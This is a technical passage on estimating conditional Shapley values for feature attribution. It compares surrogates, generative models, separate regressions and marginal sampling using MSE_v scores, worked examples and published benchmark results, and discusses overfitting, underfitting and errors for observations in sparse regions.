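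Other work explains TabPFN's own predictions. *Explaining TabPFN*, in the documentation of the shapiq software package, describes a method that removes the columns outside S from both the context and the observation, then predicts again. This resembles separate regression, except that the targets in the context are the real outcomes instead of f(x). Mindful Modeler's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* notes that such methods become more attractive when refitting takes little compute, but that their interpretation changes. They compare the predictions of different models, so with correlated features they are truer to the data than to any one model.

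*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds attribution into the model, which computes attributions for its own predictions in 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for Kernel SHAP. These attributions agree closely with Kernel SHAP's (R² = 0.963). As with FastSHAP, this agreement does not show that the underlying estimates of v(S) are accurate.

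## Measuring and comparing the accuracy of the estimates

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true v(S), so an analyst cannot measure an estimator's error directly. But the analyst can run f on any held-out row, and Frye and colleagues showed that this is enough to rank estimators. Their score is MSE_v, which the previous section used for real data:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-\hat v(S,x^{(i)})\bigr)^2$$

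Here N is the number of held-out observations, N_S is the number of coalitions (usually all except the empty and full ones), and the hat marks an estimate.

### What the score contains

Even a perfect estimate of v(S) usually differs from f(x), so it may seem odd to compare the two. The justification is the same expansion that explains surrogate training, with v̂(S) in place of the guess c. The product of f(x) − v(S) and v(S) − v̂(S) again averages to zero, which leaves

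$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-\hat v(S))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v(S)-\hat v(S))^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(S))^2\bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the error of the estimate, which the analyst wants to know. The second comes from variation in f(x) that the known features do not determine, so no estimator can reduce it. Because this second term is the same for every method, the difference between two methods' scores estimates the difference between their errors.

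In the running example with S = {2}, the correct value is 0.8 × x2 and the floor is 0.36, the variance of x1 given x2. The table shows how five estimates would score over many held-out rows.

| Estimate of v({2}) | Floor | Error of the estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × x2 (correct) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 × x2 (underfitted) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 1.2 × x2 (too steep) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
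| 0 (marginal expectation) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| f of the training row with the nearest x2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

For the underfitted estimate, the error is the average of (0.8x2 − 0.4x2)², which is 0.4² = 0.16 because x2 has variance 1. The estimate that is too steep gets the same score, so MSE_v can't be used to tell whether an estimate is too steep or too flat.

The estimate in the last row shows why the observations must be held out. On its own training rows, the nearest row to each observation would be the observation itself, so the estimate would score 0, well below the floor. The derivation fails there because v̂ already contains the f(x) it is supposed to predict, so the product no longer averages to zero.

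### Frye and colleagues' comparison of generators and surrogates

Frye and colleagues scored both of their learned methods on four data sets. The predictive models were classifiers, so the scores are squared differences in probability. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten fits with the same settings.

| Data set | Marginal sampling | Generative model | Surrogate | Empirical optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
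| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 ± 0.0007 | 0.0441 ± 0.0002 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 ± 0.0009 | 0.0200 ± 0.0001 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 ± 0.0006 | 0.0250 ± 0.0001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 ± 0.0005 | 0.0121 ± 0.0001 | – |

The drug survey is the most informative because exact matching gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error, 0.0436. Subtracting this leaves an avoidable error of 0.0198 for marginal sampling, 0.0100 for the generative model and 0.0005 for the surrogate. The generative model had about half the avoidable error of marginal sampling, and the surrogate had almost none.

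Percentage differences in the raw score can understate differences in error. The surrogate's score is only 18% lower than the generative model's, but its error is 95% lower. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reports a 3% lead for TabPFN over VAEAC on the abalone data. For the same reason, this could be a much larger improvement in the estimates of v(S), but we can't tell without knowing the floor.

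On all four data sets, the gap between the two methods was much larger than the spread between fits. Frye and colleagues report that the surrogate needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model to reach the same standard error.

Sampling also raises a generator's MSE_v slightly. In the running example, drawing K values of x1 from a perfect generator adds 0.36/K to the score for S = {2}. This is 0.036 for K = 10 and about 0.001 for K = 250, so generators score worse in a comparison with few samples than they would with more computation.

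### Why a good score does not guarantee good attributions

The Shapley formula uses differences between values of v(S), so errors can cancel. Suppose an estimator in the running example is 0.5 too high for both single-feature coalitions at the observation (2, 2), returning v({1}) = 2.5 and v({2}) = 2.1. Then φ1 = ½(2.5 − 0) + ½(2 − 2.1) = 1.2 and φ2 = 0.8, which are the correct values. If the second error has the opposite sign, so that v({2}) = 1.1, the attributions become 1.7 and 0.3, although the squared error in v(S) is still 0.25 for each of the two coalitions.

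Errors in the estimated conditional expectations cancel completely in the Shapley values if they depend only on how many features are known. By linearity, the estimated Shapley values equal the correct ones plus the Shapley values of the errors. The errors' Shapley values are equal by symmetry and sum to zero by efficiency, because the empty and full coalitions have no error, so each is zero. Errors that favour particular features do not cancel in this way.

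The score also depends on how coalitions are weighted. Frye and colleagues average over coalitions drawn with the Shapley weights, while Olsen and colleagues weight every coalition equally. With ten features, only 10 of the 1,022 coalitions that need an estimate have one known feature. An extra squared error of 0.1 in all ten would raise the equally weighted score by about 0.001, even though these coalitions have a large effect on the Shapley values.

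Olsen and colleagues found that the measures sometimes disagreed in their VAEAC simulations, where they knew the true values. Their 2022 paper calls the criterion EPE_v and uses MSE_v for the squared error against the true v(S). The table uses this report's terms and shows results for 1,000 training rows.

| Features | Method | MSE_v | Squared error in v(S) | Mean absolute error in Shapley values |
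|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian | 0.3728 | 0.0185 | 0.0384 |
| 10 | VAEAC, uniform masking | 0.3795 | 0.0152 | 0.0288 |
| 25 | Gaussian | 0.3880 | 0.0468 | 0.0368 |
| 25 | VAEAC, uniform masking | 0.4164 | 0.0800 | 0.0321 |

With ten features, the Gaussian method had a lower MSE_v than VAEAC, but its Shapley values had a third more error. VAEAC was also closer to the true v(S), so the MSE_v ranking was wrong even for the quantity MSE_v is meant to measure. Olsen and colleagues suggest that errors in v(S) may have cancelled, but that cannot be the whole explanation.

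Subtracting the floor of 0.3609 gives errors of 0.0119 for the Gaussian method and 0.0186 for VAEAC, instead of the 0.0185 and 0.0152 in the table. Sampling noise probably explains the discrepancy, because the product in the derivation averages to zero only over many observations, and each of the 20 repetitions had 100 test rows.

The results with 25 features are better evidence that errors in v(S) can cancel out in the Shapley values. VAEAC's squared error in v(S) was 71% larger than the Gaussian method's, but its Shapley values were 13% more accurate. With 50 or more features, all three measures ranked the methods in the same order.

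Scoring the methods on the same rows reduces the noise in the comparison. In the running example, the true scores of the estimates 0.8 × x2 and 0.7 × x2 differ by 0.01. With 250 held-out rows, each score has a standard error of about 0.03. The average row-by-row difference has a standard error of only 0.008, because most of the noise affects both estimates equally. That is still too large to distinguish the two estimates reliably, but with 4,000 rows it falls to 0.002.

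### Olsen and colleagues' comparison of six classes of methods

*A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2024; first released as a preprint in 2023) is the broadest comparison. It covers marginal sampling, the kernel estimator, methods that assume a particular distribution, generative models, separate regressions and surrogates.

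The simulations used the same design as in the previous section, but with seven formulas for the outcome, ranging from a weighted sum to cosines with four interactions. For each formula, Olsen and colleagues fitted a predictive model of the same form and scored the methods by the average absolute error in the Shapley values.

Methods that assumed the correct distribution, or one close to it, were usually the most accurate. Generative models generally came next when the correlation was low or moderate. Separate regressions improved as the correlation rose, and projection pursuit was especially accurate at a correlation of 0.9. Marginal sampling did well with independent features but was often the worst method when the correlation was high.

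The accuracy ranking of the methods hardly changed with 100 or 5,000 training rows, except that marginal sampling did relatively better with 100. When the features followed the skewed Burr distribution, the method that assumed this distribution was the most accurate, and VAEAC was generally second.

Separate linear regressions did best when f was a weighted sum of correlated features, but did poorly once f included two products of features. The running example shows why. If f were x1 × x2, then v({1}) would be x1 times the mean of x2 given x1, or 0.8 × x1², which a straight line can't fit.

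Olsen and colleagues therefore recommend a regression that has a similar form to f and is flexible enough to capture v(S). Their results on real data support this advice. The table repeats some of the MSE_v scores from the previous section and adds scores for other methods from their preprint.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes | Wine | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Form of f* | *Projection pursuit* | *Linear* | *Random forest* | *CatBoost* |
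| Marginal sampling | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate CatBoost | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Neural surrogate, Olsen design | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
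| Neural surrogate, Frye design | 1.244 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |

On each of these data sets, a separate regression of the same form as f had the lowest score or tied for it. When Olsen and colleagues added the sex feature to the abalone data, VAEAC's score became slightly lower than projection pursuit's (1.180 against 1.185).

The wine result most strongly supports matching the form of f, since separate random forests scored well below every method not based on trees. The census result is much weaker evidence. CatBoost led by 0.001 on a test set of only 162 people, which Olsen and colleagues kept small because of memory limits. They also describe the benefit of matching f in the simulations as minuscule.

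The comparison also favours regressions in one respect, because Olsen and colleagues tuned the settings of most regressions but not those of the generative models. Tuning mattered a great deal in the simulations but little on the census data, where random forests with default settings and fewer trees scored 0.028 instead of 0.027 and cut the training time by 99.5%.

In the simulations, MSE_v and the error in the Shapley values were roughly linearly related and ranked the methods similarly. MSE_v is therefore a reasonable guide to large differences between methods, but because it is an average, it can hide large errors on rare observations.

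### Why the two studies rank generators and surrogates differently

Frye and colleagues found surrogates more accurate than generative models on every data set they tested. In Olsen and colleagues' table, the generative model VAEAC is more accurate than both neural surrogates on the diabetes, wine and census data. On the abalone data, only the surrogate that Olsen and colleagues designed is more accurate than VAEAC. Chen and colleagues suggested in a survey that surrogates may work better in practice, citing Frye and colleagues' result, but their survey predates Olsen and colleagues' larger comparison.

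The two studies tested different generators. Frye and colleagues' version rebuilds the whole row, so it may be weaker than VAEAC. This could partly explain the surrogate's advantage in the first study.

The surrogates differed as well. To save time on the real data, Olsen and colleagues did not search for the best network size and gave the Frye design 256 units per layer instead of 512. They also trained it on the census data for 3,000 epochs, compared with 5,000 in the original study.

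Both neural surrogates scored worse than marginal sampling on the census data. A well-trained, flexible surrogate should at least match marginal sampling, because it could learn to return the marginal expectation if nothing better were available. The worse scores therefore suggest a problem with training rather than a weakness of surrogates in general. However, tuning does not explain everything, because generative models still usually beat the neural surrogates at low and moderate correlations in the simulations, where Olsen and colleagues did tune the surrogates.

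The scoring may also have contributed. Frye and colleagues scored their surrogate with the same coalition weights they used in training. Olsen and colleagues trained that surrogate design with the same weights but weighted all coalitions equally when scoring it, so the surrogate had trained relatively little on the mid-sized coalitions that dominated the score.

Three of Frye and colleagues' four predictive models were neural networks, while the other study used projection pursuit, linear and tree models. If a surrogate is more accurate when its form matches that of f, a neural surrogate should do better in Frye and colleagues' study.

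Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. I would not treat either ranking as a general rule. An analyst with enough time should train both a generator and a surrogate and compare them on their own data.

### A procedure for choosing and validating a method

The following order puts the cheap checks first. It assumes that the analyst has already decided to estimate conditional expectations.

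1. **Check whether the features are dependent.** If they are independent or very nearly so, use marginal sampling, as Olsen and colleagues recommend. Correlations alone can miss curved relationships, so plot pairs of features as well.

2. **Divide the data into training, validation and test rows.** Use the validation rows to choose settings and stop training, and keep the test rows for the final comparison. The best of many validation scores is partly luck and will usually look better than it should.

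3. **Score some simple methods.** Marginal sampling and separate linear regressions take little time. For numerical features, add the Gaussian copula. A learned method that cannot beat these is not worth using.

4. **Choose candidates that suit the task.** With up to about ten features, try separate regressions of similar form to f. With many more, use a single generator or surrogate, or explain groups of related features together. A generator suits several predictive models built on the same data, while a surrogate suits a slow f or a large number of explanations.

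5. **Tune each candidate by its validation MSE_v.** This applies to generators too, because their own training score ignores f. Weight the coalitions as the Shapley calculation does, and also report the score for each coalition size so that a good average cannot hide poor estimates for small coalitions.

6. **Compare the finalists on the same test rows and coalitions.** Calculate the difference in squared error for each row, average over the coalitions first, and use the spread across rows to find the standard error. Fit each network several times with different random starts. If the differences are within the noise, choose the simpler or faster method.

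7. **Test the attributions in a simulation.** Draw artificial rows from a distribution with known conditional expectations, such as a Gaussian copula fitted to the real table. Train the finalists on these rows and compare their Shapley values with the true ones. The copula method has an unfair advantage in this test, so use it mainly to compare the learned methods.

8. **Explain some real predictions with the two best methods.** Choose methods that work differently, such as a generator and a separate regression. If they disagree about which features matter most, at least one of them is wrong, even if both have good scores. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods learned from the same rows and may share the same errors.

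## How overfitting and underfitting change the attributions

Overfitting and underfitting can shift the attributions in opposite directions. In the running example, suppose a surrogate underfits and returns 0.8 for v({2}) instead of 1.6. Then φ1 = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0.8) = 1.6 and φ2 = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.4, instead of the correct 1.2 and 0.8. Now suppose the surrogate overfits and returns 2 for v({2}) because it has memorised f's output for the row with x2 = 2. Then both attributions are 1.

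Both pairs of attributions add up to 2, as the correct pair does. The total depends only on v for the empty and full coalitions, which need no learned estimator, so the efficiency property holds however inaccurate the estimates for the other coalitions are.

### From an error in v(S) to an error in the attributions

Write the estimate as v̂ = v + e, where e(S) is the error for coalition S. By linearity,

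$$\phi_j(\hat v)=\phi_j(v)+\phi_j(e)$$

so the error in the attributions is the Shapley value of the error itself. An estimate of v(S) that is too high raises the attributions of the features in S and lowers those of the features outside it. Collecting the terms of the Shapley formula that contain v(S) gives the amount that moves from one group to the other:

$$\frac{e(S)}{\binom{M}{|S|}}$$

The features in S share this gain equally, and the others share the loss equally. In the running example, M is 2 and S has one feature, so half of the error moves from one feature to the other. The estimate of 0.8 is 0.8 too low, so 0.4 moves from x2 to x1.

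With ten features, an error of 1 in the estimate for a single known feature shifts a total of 0.1 in attribution between that feature and the other nine. The same error for one coalition of five features shifts only 1/252, or about 0.004, between those five and the other five. But there are 252 coalitions of that size, so an error that recurs across many of them can matter just as much.

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) bound how much attributions can change when v changes. They were studying the effect of small changes to a model or its input, but their bound applies to any change in v, including estimation errors. If every v(S) is within δ of its true value, the Euclidean norm of the attribution errors is at most 2δ√M. This is because each of the M attributions is a weighted average of differences between two values of v, and each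 difference is off by at most 2δ, so each attribution is too.

This is a worst case. The typical error in an attribution depends on whether the errors in the estimates are related. Suppose there are ten features and every estimate is typically off by 0.1. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and each attribution is typically off by about 0.016. But if the estimator is 0.1 too high whenever x1 is among the known features, x1's attribution is too high by 0.09. Related errors are more likely with a single network, because all the coalitions share its weights.

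Two estimates with the same MSE_v can shift the attributions in opposite directions. Of the two equally scored estimates in the previous section, 0.4 × x2 gives attributions of 1.6 and 0.4 at the observation (2, 2), while 1.2 × x2 gives 0.8 and 1.2. They disagree about which feature matters more, and an analyst could not use MSE_v to choose between them.

### Estimation error and approximation error

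Chen and colleagues listed the effect of imperfect surrogates and generators on the attributions as an open question in 2022. Zhao and colleagues offer a framework for it. Let v̂_N be the estimate from N observations and v̂_∞ the estimate that the same method would approach with unlimited data. Then

$$\hat v_N-v=\underbrace{(\hat v_N-\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(\hat v_\infty-v)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

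The estimator overfits at a point where the estimation error is large and underfits where the approximation error is large. Applying the Shapley formula to both errors splits the attribution error into two corresponding parts. Zhao and colleagues call the part due to estimation error *observation bias* and the part due to approximation error *structural bias*.

They call an explanation "over-informative" if its observation bias is large, because it may credit features that carry no information about the prediction. They call it "under-informative" if its structural bias is large, because it may miss information that a feature does carry. These names fit the typical cases but do not indicate the direction of the error, since both definitions use absolute values. "Bias" is also a slightly odd word for observation bias, which comes from chance variation in one particular table and could average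 out to nearly zero over many tables.

The near-match estimator from the first section illustrates the trade-off between the two errors. It estimates v({2}) by averaging x1 over the rows with x2 near 2. The table gives its errors for a data set of 1,000 rows.

| Rows included | Number of rows | Approximation error | Typical estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 from 1.9 to 2.1 | 11 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
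| x2 from 1.7 to 2.3 | 34 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| x2 from 1.5 to 2.5 | 61 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| x2 from 1 to 3 | 157 | −0.39 | 0.05 |
| All | 1,000 | −1.60 | 0.03 |

The attributions are off by half of each amount. Of these five ranges, 1.7 to 2.3 has the smallest combined error. With 100,000 rows, the narrowest range would have the smallest, because its estimation error would fall to about 0.02 while the approximation errors would stay the same. Including every row gives the marginal expectation, which is very stable but a very inaccurate estimate of the conditional expectation.

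A neural network has no explicit range, but its settings have a similar effect. More hidden units and longer training let it respond to finer differences between rows, which lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights), early stopping and smaller layers do the reverse.

Linear surrogates are a clear case of underfitting. On the abalone data with seven features, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reports an MSE_v of 2.912 for a linear surrogate and 1.684 for separate linear regressions. With sums of smooth curves in place of linear functions, the surrogate scores 2.611 and the separate regressions 1.298. The surrogates' extra error is likely to come from their inability to change the slope on one feature when another becomes known. Sampling noise is a less likely cause, since a linear surrogate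 for seven features has only 15 coefficients and there were 3,133 training rows.

The line between approximation error and estimation error is less firm than it looks in the equation, because it depends on what the analyst would keep fixed as the data grew. If the range in the table stays at 1 to 3, the shortfall of 0.39 is approximation error. If the analyst would narrow the range as rows accumulated, the estimate would eventually reach 1.6, and the shortfall would be estimation error. Errors from poor training are also hard to classify. Olsen and colleagues point out that a regression's accuracy depends partly on its optimisation. Zhao and colleagues count the results of incomplete training as structural bias, although more data might change how well the training goes.

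### Structural bias depends on the target

Zhao and colleagues define both errors against the conditional expectation because they want explanations that are true to the data. By that standard, marginal sampling has an approximation error of −1.6 for v({2}) in the running example, so its attributions of 2 and 0 have structural biases of 0.8 and −0.8.

Janzing and colleagues, who defend the marginal version, would not call this an error. By their standard, a perfect conditional surrogate would instead be off by 0.8. The framework takes the target as given, so it cannot be used to decide which version is right.

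Zhao and colleagues further divide the approximation error of marginal sampling into error from completed rows that could never occur and error from giving possible rows the wrong probabilities. In the running example, all of the error is of the second kind, because the two normally distributed features can take any pair of values, however rare. The objection that marginal sampling runs f on impossible inputs therefore does not apply to this example.

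Some structural bias is an error whether the target is the conditional or the marginal value, though. The underfitted surrogate at the start of this section returned 0.8 for v({2}), when the conditional value is 1.6 and the marginal value is 0, so its attributions of 1.6 and 0.4 are wrong for both targets.

### What a perfect fit to the training data produces

Yeh and colleagues prove that a surrogate that minimized its training error would reproduce the exact-matching averages from the first section.

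The proof is short. With m training rows, the loss is

$$\sum_S w(S)\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-g(x_S^{(i)},S)\bigr)^2$$

where w(S) is the probability that the masking scheme gives to coalition S. Take one coalition and one set of known values, such as x2 = 2. All the rows with those values look identical to the surrogate once the other features are hidden, so it must return the same number c for all of them. These rows contribute

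$$\frac{w(S)}{m}\sum_{i:\,x_S^{(i)}=x_S}\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-c\bigr)^2$$

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

$$\sum_{i:\,x_S^{(i)}=x_S}\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-c\bigr)=0$$

so the best c is the average of f over the matching rows. A sufficiently flexible surrogate can choose c separately for every coalition and every set of known values, and it therefore reaches the minimum only by returning the matching average each time. The masking scheme makes no difference, provided that w(S) is above zero.

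If the features are continuous, each value usually occurs only once in the table. The only row that matches a training observation on any known feature is the observation itself, so v̂(S) = f(x) for every coalition except the empty one. As Sundararajan and Najmi showed for exact matching, the first feature to become known is then credited with the whole difference between f(x) and the average prediction, and the rest get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all of them receive the same attribution, regardless of how f uses them. In the running example, this gives the attributions of 1 and 1.

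In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model, exact matching gave attributions that differed from feature to feature, and those for body mass index varied more across patients than those for sex. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical attributions. Treating rows as matches if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations on each known feature prevented this, but the two settings gave different attributions, and they found no clear way to choose the amount of smoothing.

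The distortion is different when only some features have unique values. Suppose f depends only on a yes-or-no feature, and the table also contains a customer number. Under exact matching, the customer number identifies the row and therefore the prediction, so it receives half the credit.

Extreme underfitting also produces equal attributions, so they don't prove that a surrogate has overfit. If a surrogate returns the average prediction for every incomplete coalition, the last feature to become known always receives the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and each feature comes last equally often. In the running example, v({1}) and v({2}) would both be 0, and the attributions would again be 1 and 1. We can distinguish the two cases by the training loss, which is close to zero under the perfect fit and high under extreme underfitting.

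Yeh and colleagues' result fixes the surrogate's output only for known values that occur in the training table, so a perfect fit guarantees equal shares only for training observations. For a new observation, the output depends on how the network interpolates between training rows. If it copied the training row with the nearest x2, its estimates of v({2}) in the running example would centre on 1.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. φ2 would then typically be off by 0.3 in either direction, so the attributions for new observations would be mostly noise.

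Yeh and colleagues add that a surrogate's training uses f's outputs only for real rows, whereas the true conditional expectation also depends on f's behaviour at plausible inputs missing from the table. If f had a sharp spike between two training rows, the surrogate could not learn about it. Using a generator might reveal the spike, because the analyst runs f on newly completed rows. This is a minor concern if f is smooth.

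### How far regularisation helps

Yeh and colleagues' argument assumes a surrogate trained to the minimum of its training loss, but nobody trains one that far. Analysts limit the network's size, penalise large weights and choose settings by the loss on held-out rows, which rises when the network memorises the training rows. Yeh and colleagues concede that a strongly regularised surrogate need not converge to the matching averages.

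Frye and colleagues' surrogate scored nearly perfectly on the drug survey, but that does not refute the objection. Exact matching works well on that survey, so a surrogate that only reproduced the matching averages would also have scored well.

Yeh and colleagues' surrogate for the census data had a mean squared error of 0.0136 on the training rows and 0.0278 on the validation rows. A gap of that size suggests some overfitting, but the validation loss would probably have been far worse if the surrogate had simply memorised the table.

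They then tested how much can be learned about the attributions from the validation loss. They had made the predictive model favour one sex, and they fine-tuned the surrogate to hide this. The fine-tuning pushed the surrogate's output the opposite way in regions with little data, while keeping it close to the original on real rows. The validation loss only moved from 0.0278 to 0.0277, but the average attribution for sex fell by more than half. Two surrogates with practically the same held-out loss can therefore give very different explanations. The result does not show that ordinary training often produces such errors, because they built the second surrogate on purpose.

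Regularisation also applies to all coalitions at once, although they may need different amounts of it. In the running example, knowing x1 determines f exactly, so the targets have no noise. When only x2 is known, the targets scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.6. Stopping training early to limit overfitting when only x2 is known may leave the surrogate imprecise when x1 is known. It might return 1.9 for v({1}) and still overfit slightly for v({2}), returning 1.8. The attributions would then be 1.05 and 0.95, making the features look almost equally important.

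### Two audits of surrogate explanations

Zhao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in explanations of two XGBoost models (ensembles of decision trees), one for the bicycle rentals and one for the census incomes. They didn't know the true conditional attributions, so they used cases where they knew some property of the right answer.

For structural bias, they used features that carry the same information. They added minutes worked per week to the census table, which already records hours worked per week. Each determines the other, so learning either one has the same effect on the expected prediction, and by symmetry their conditional attributions must be equal. In the bicycle data, the temperature and the "feels like" temperature have a correlation of 0.99, so their attributions should be similar.

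Marginal sampling, three other methods that ignore dependence between features, and TreeSHAP (a fast method for tree models) gave all the credit to hours and none to minutes, measured by average absolute attribution over 100 predictions. The surrogate credited both, but not equally. It did better on the two temperatures, which received similar amounts.

The surrogate has to learn the link between hours and income twice, once from inputs that show only hours and once from inputs that show only minutes, and nothing in its design forces the two versions to agree. Zhao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to structural bias, but a finite sample or an unlucky training run could also have produced it, and the test does not separate these causes. Equal credit would not have proved the surrogate right, because one that had memorised its training rows would give every feature the same attribution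 when explaining those rows and would pass the test with no mismatch.

To measure observation bias, they estimated the attributions from random samples of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows and compared them with estimates from the full training sets (15,379 rows for the bicycle data and 32,561 for the census data). The marginal attributions stabilized by about 1,000 rows. The surrogate's attributions were much more sensitive to sample size. On the census data, they were still much further from their full-data values at 10,000 rows than the other methods' attributions were from theirs.

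A method that replaces missing features with one fixed reference row had no observation bias at any sample size, because it learns nothing from the sample. Low observation bias alone therefore does not show that a method is accurate. The full training set also only approximates unlimited data. A sample of 10,000 bicycle records contains about two-thirds of the full training set, which makes the remaining error look smaller than it is. Differences between training runs may make it look larger.

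The slow improvement is due more to the network's flexibility than to the conditional target. In the running example, a straight-line regression of x1 on x2 with 1,000 rows estimates v({2}) to within about 0.04, hardly worse than the 0.03 for the marginal average. However, this regression works well only because the true relationship between x1 and x2 is linear.

### How a generative model goes wrong

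A generator's samples can be in the wrong position or have the wrong spread. The spread matters when f is curved, as in the earlier example f(x) = x1². The table shows the effect on that model's attributions at the observation (2, 2), where the prediction is 4 and the average prediction is 1.

| Generated values of x1 when x2 = 2 | v({2}) | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (mean 1.6, standard deviation 0.6) | 2.92 | 2.04 | 0.96 |
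| Too narrow (mean 1.6, standard deviation 0.2) | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| Too broad (mean 1.6, standard deviation 1) | 3.56 | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| Memorised (always 2) | 4.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| x2 ignored (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Samples that are too narrow reduce φ2 here because the square curves upwards. If f were −x1², they would raise it.

Overfitting typically makes a generator's samples too narrow. If the known values are unique, the training table contains only one completion for them, and the training score is highest when the generator puts all its probability on that completion. For a decoder whose output is already centred on the hidden training value, shrinking the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the log probability density from −0.41 to 0.69, and shrinking it to 0.01 raises it to 3.69. VAEAC's penalty for disagreement between its encoders does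 not prevent this, because the masked encoder can also identify a row from its unique known values. This is the generator's equivalent of the perfect fit, and it again makes each training observation's attributions equal.

This mistake is easy to detect on held-out rows. For new rows with x2 = 2, the average log density is −0.91 for the correct distribution, −3.81 for the narrow one and −1.10 for the broad one. The broad distribution scores only 0.19 below the correct one, even though its error in v({2}) is twice that of the narrow one. Selecting a generator by its held-out probability therefore protects well against samples that are too narrow, but much less against samples that are too broad.

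Broad samples usually mean that the generator makes too little use of the known features. The latent variable may be too small, training may have been too short, or a single encoder may not suit every row. Lu and colleagues warn that this last problem, called amortisation error, can bias the Shapley values. If the generator ignores the known features entirely, the samples follow the overall distribution of the missing features, and the analyst gets marginal attributions instead of conditional ones.

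Frye and colleagues' generator, which rebuilds the whole row from the latent variable, can also fail if the weight β is too high, because the latent variable may then carry almost no information. In that case, the rebuilt rows are random rows from the population, and v̂(S) is close to the average prediction for every incomplete coalition. Every feature then receives an equal share, as with the surrogate that has learned nothing.

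A generator can also match the mean and spread of each missing feature but miss the dependence between features. Suppose f is the product of two missing features. Given the known features, each has a mean of 1, and their covariance is 0.3. The correct expectation is 1 × 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, but a generator that draws the two features independently will return 1. Plots of one feature at a time would not reveal this error.

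## Errors for observations in sparse regions

An estimator with a good average score can still give a badly wrong explanation for a particular person. This is most likely when the person falls in a sparse region, a part of the feature space with few or no training observations.

### One outlier among 100 rows

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with f(x) = 10x2 and two independent standard normal features. The analyst has 100 rows and wants to explain the prediction of 10 for one of them, an outlier at (5, 1). The prediction is independent of x1, so v({1}) should be 0 and x2 should receive the full attribution of 10.

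Suppose the analyst estimates v(S) by exact matching. The only row with x1 = 5 is the outlier itself, so the estimate of v({1}) is 10. The estimate of v({2}) is also 10, which is correct because x2 determines f. Then φ1 = ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 5, and φ2 is also 5, so x1 receives half the credit even though it is irrelevant to f.

As the previous section showed, exact matching produces this error for every row of continuous data. The outlier differs from other rows only when the analyst accepts near matches. For an ordinary row with x1 = 0.5, about 21 of the 100 rows have x1 within 0.3 of that value, and the average of f over those rows typically differs from the correct value of 0 by about 2. For the outlier, the same range contains no other row, so the estimate is still 10. The next-largest x1 in such a table is usually about 2.5, so the range would have to extend about 2.5 in each direction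 to include another row.

### Why average loss misses these errors

Suppose an estimator is off by 3 for one observation in a thousand and right for the rest. The squared error of 9 adds only 9/1,000 = 0.009 to MSE_v. If the estimator is wrong only when one feature is known, half of the coalitions are unaffected and the increase is 0.0045. For comparison, a score computed from 250 held-out rows in the running example has a standard error of about 0.03.

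A sample of 250 held-out rows also has only a 22% chance of containing even one such observation. Even if it contains one, the analyst cannot check the estimate against that person's prediction. In the outlier example, the correct estimate of v({1}) is 0 and the prediction is 10, so the correct estimate has a squared gap of 100, while the wrong estimate of 10 has a squared gap of 0. MSE_v is lower for the correct estimate only when it averages over many people with similar known values, and a sparse region has few.

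### Ordinary values in a rare combination

An observation can be unusual even if none of its values is unusual on its own. In the running example, (2, −2) is such an observation. For each feature, about 5% of rows are at least this far from zero. But when x2 is −2, x1 has a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so a value of 2 is six standard deviations above that mean. In a table of 1,000 rows, about 34 have x1 within 0.3 of 2 and about 34 have x2 within 0.3 of −2, but almost certainly no row has both.

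With only two features, this does no harm. There are enough similar rows to estimate both v({1}) and v({2}), and v({1, 2}) is f(x) because both features are known. If the table had a third feature, v({1, 2}) would also have to be estimated, and there would be no similar rows to estimate it from. The same person can therefore be in a well-populated region for some coalitions and in a sparse one for others.

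Sundararajan and Najmi prove more generally that, under exact matching, adding a known feature can remove matching rows but never add any. An extreme value in a single feature therefore leaves few matches for every coalition that includes that feature. With ten features, that is 511 of the 1,022 coalitions that need an estimate.

An advantage of larger coalitions is that the known features usually determine more of the prediction. This helps a generator directly, because it passes the known values to f and has fewer values left to fill in. A surrogate must have learned how f behaves for that combination of known values, and its training data may contain no examples of it.

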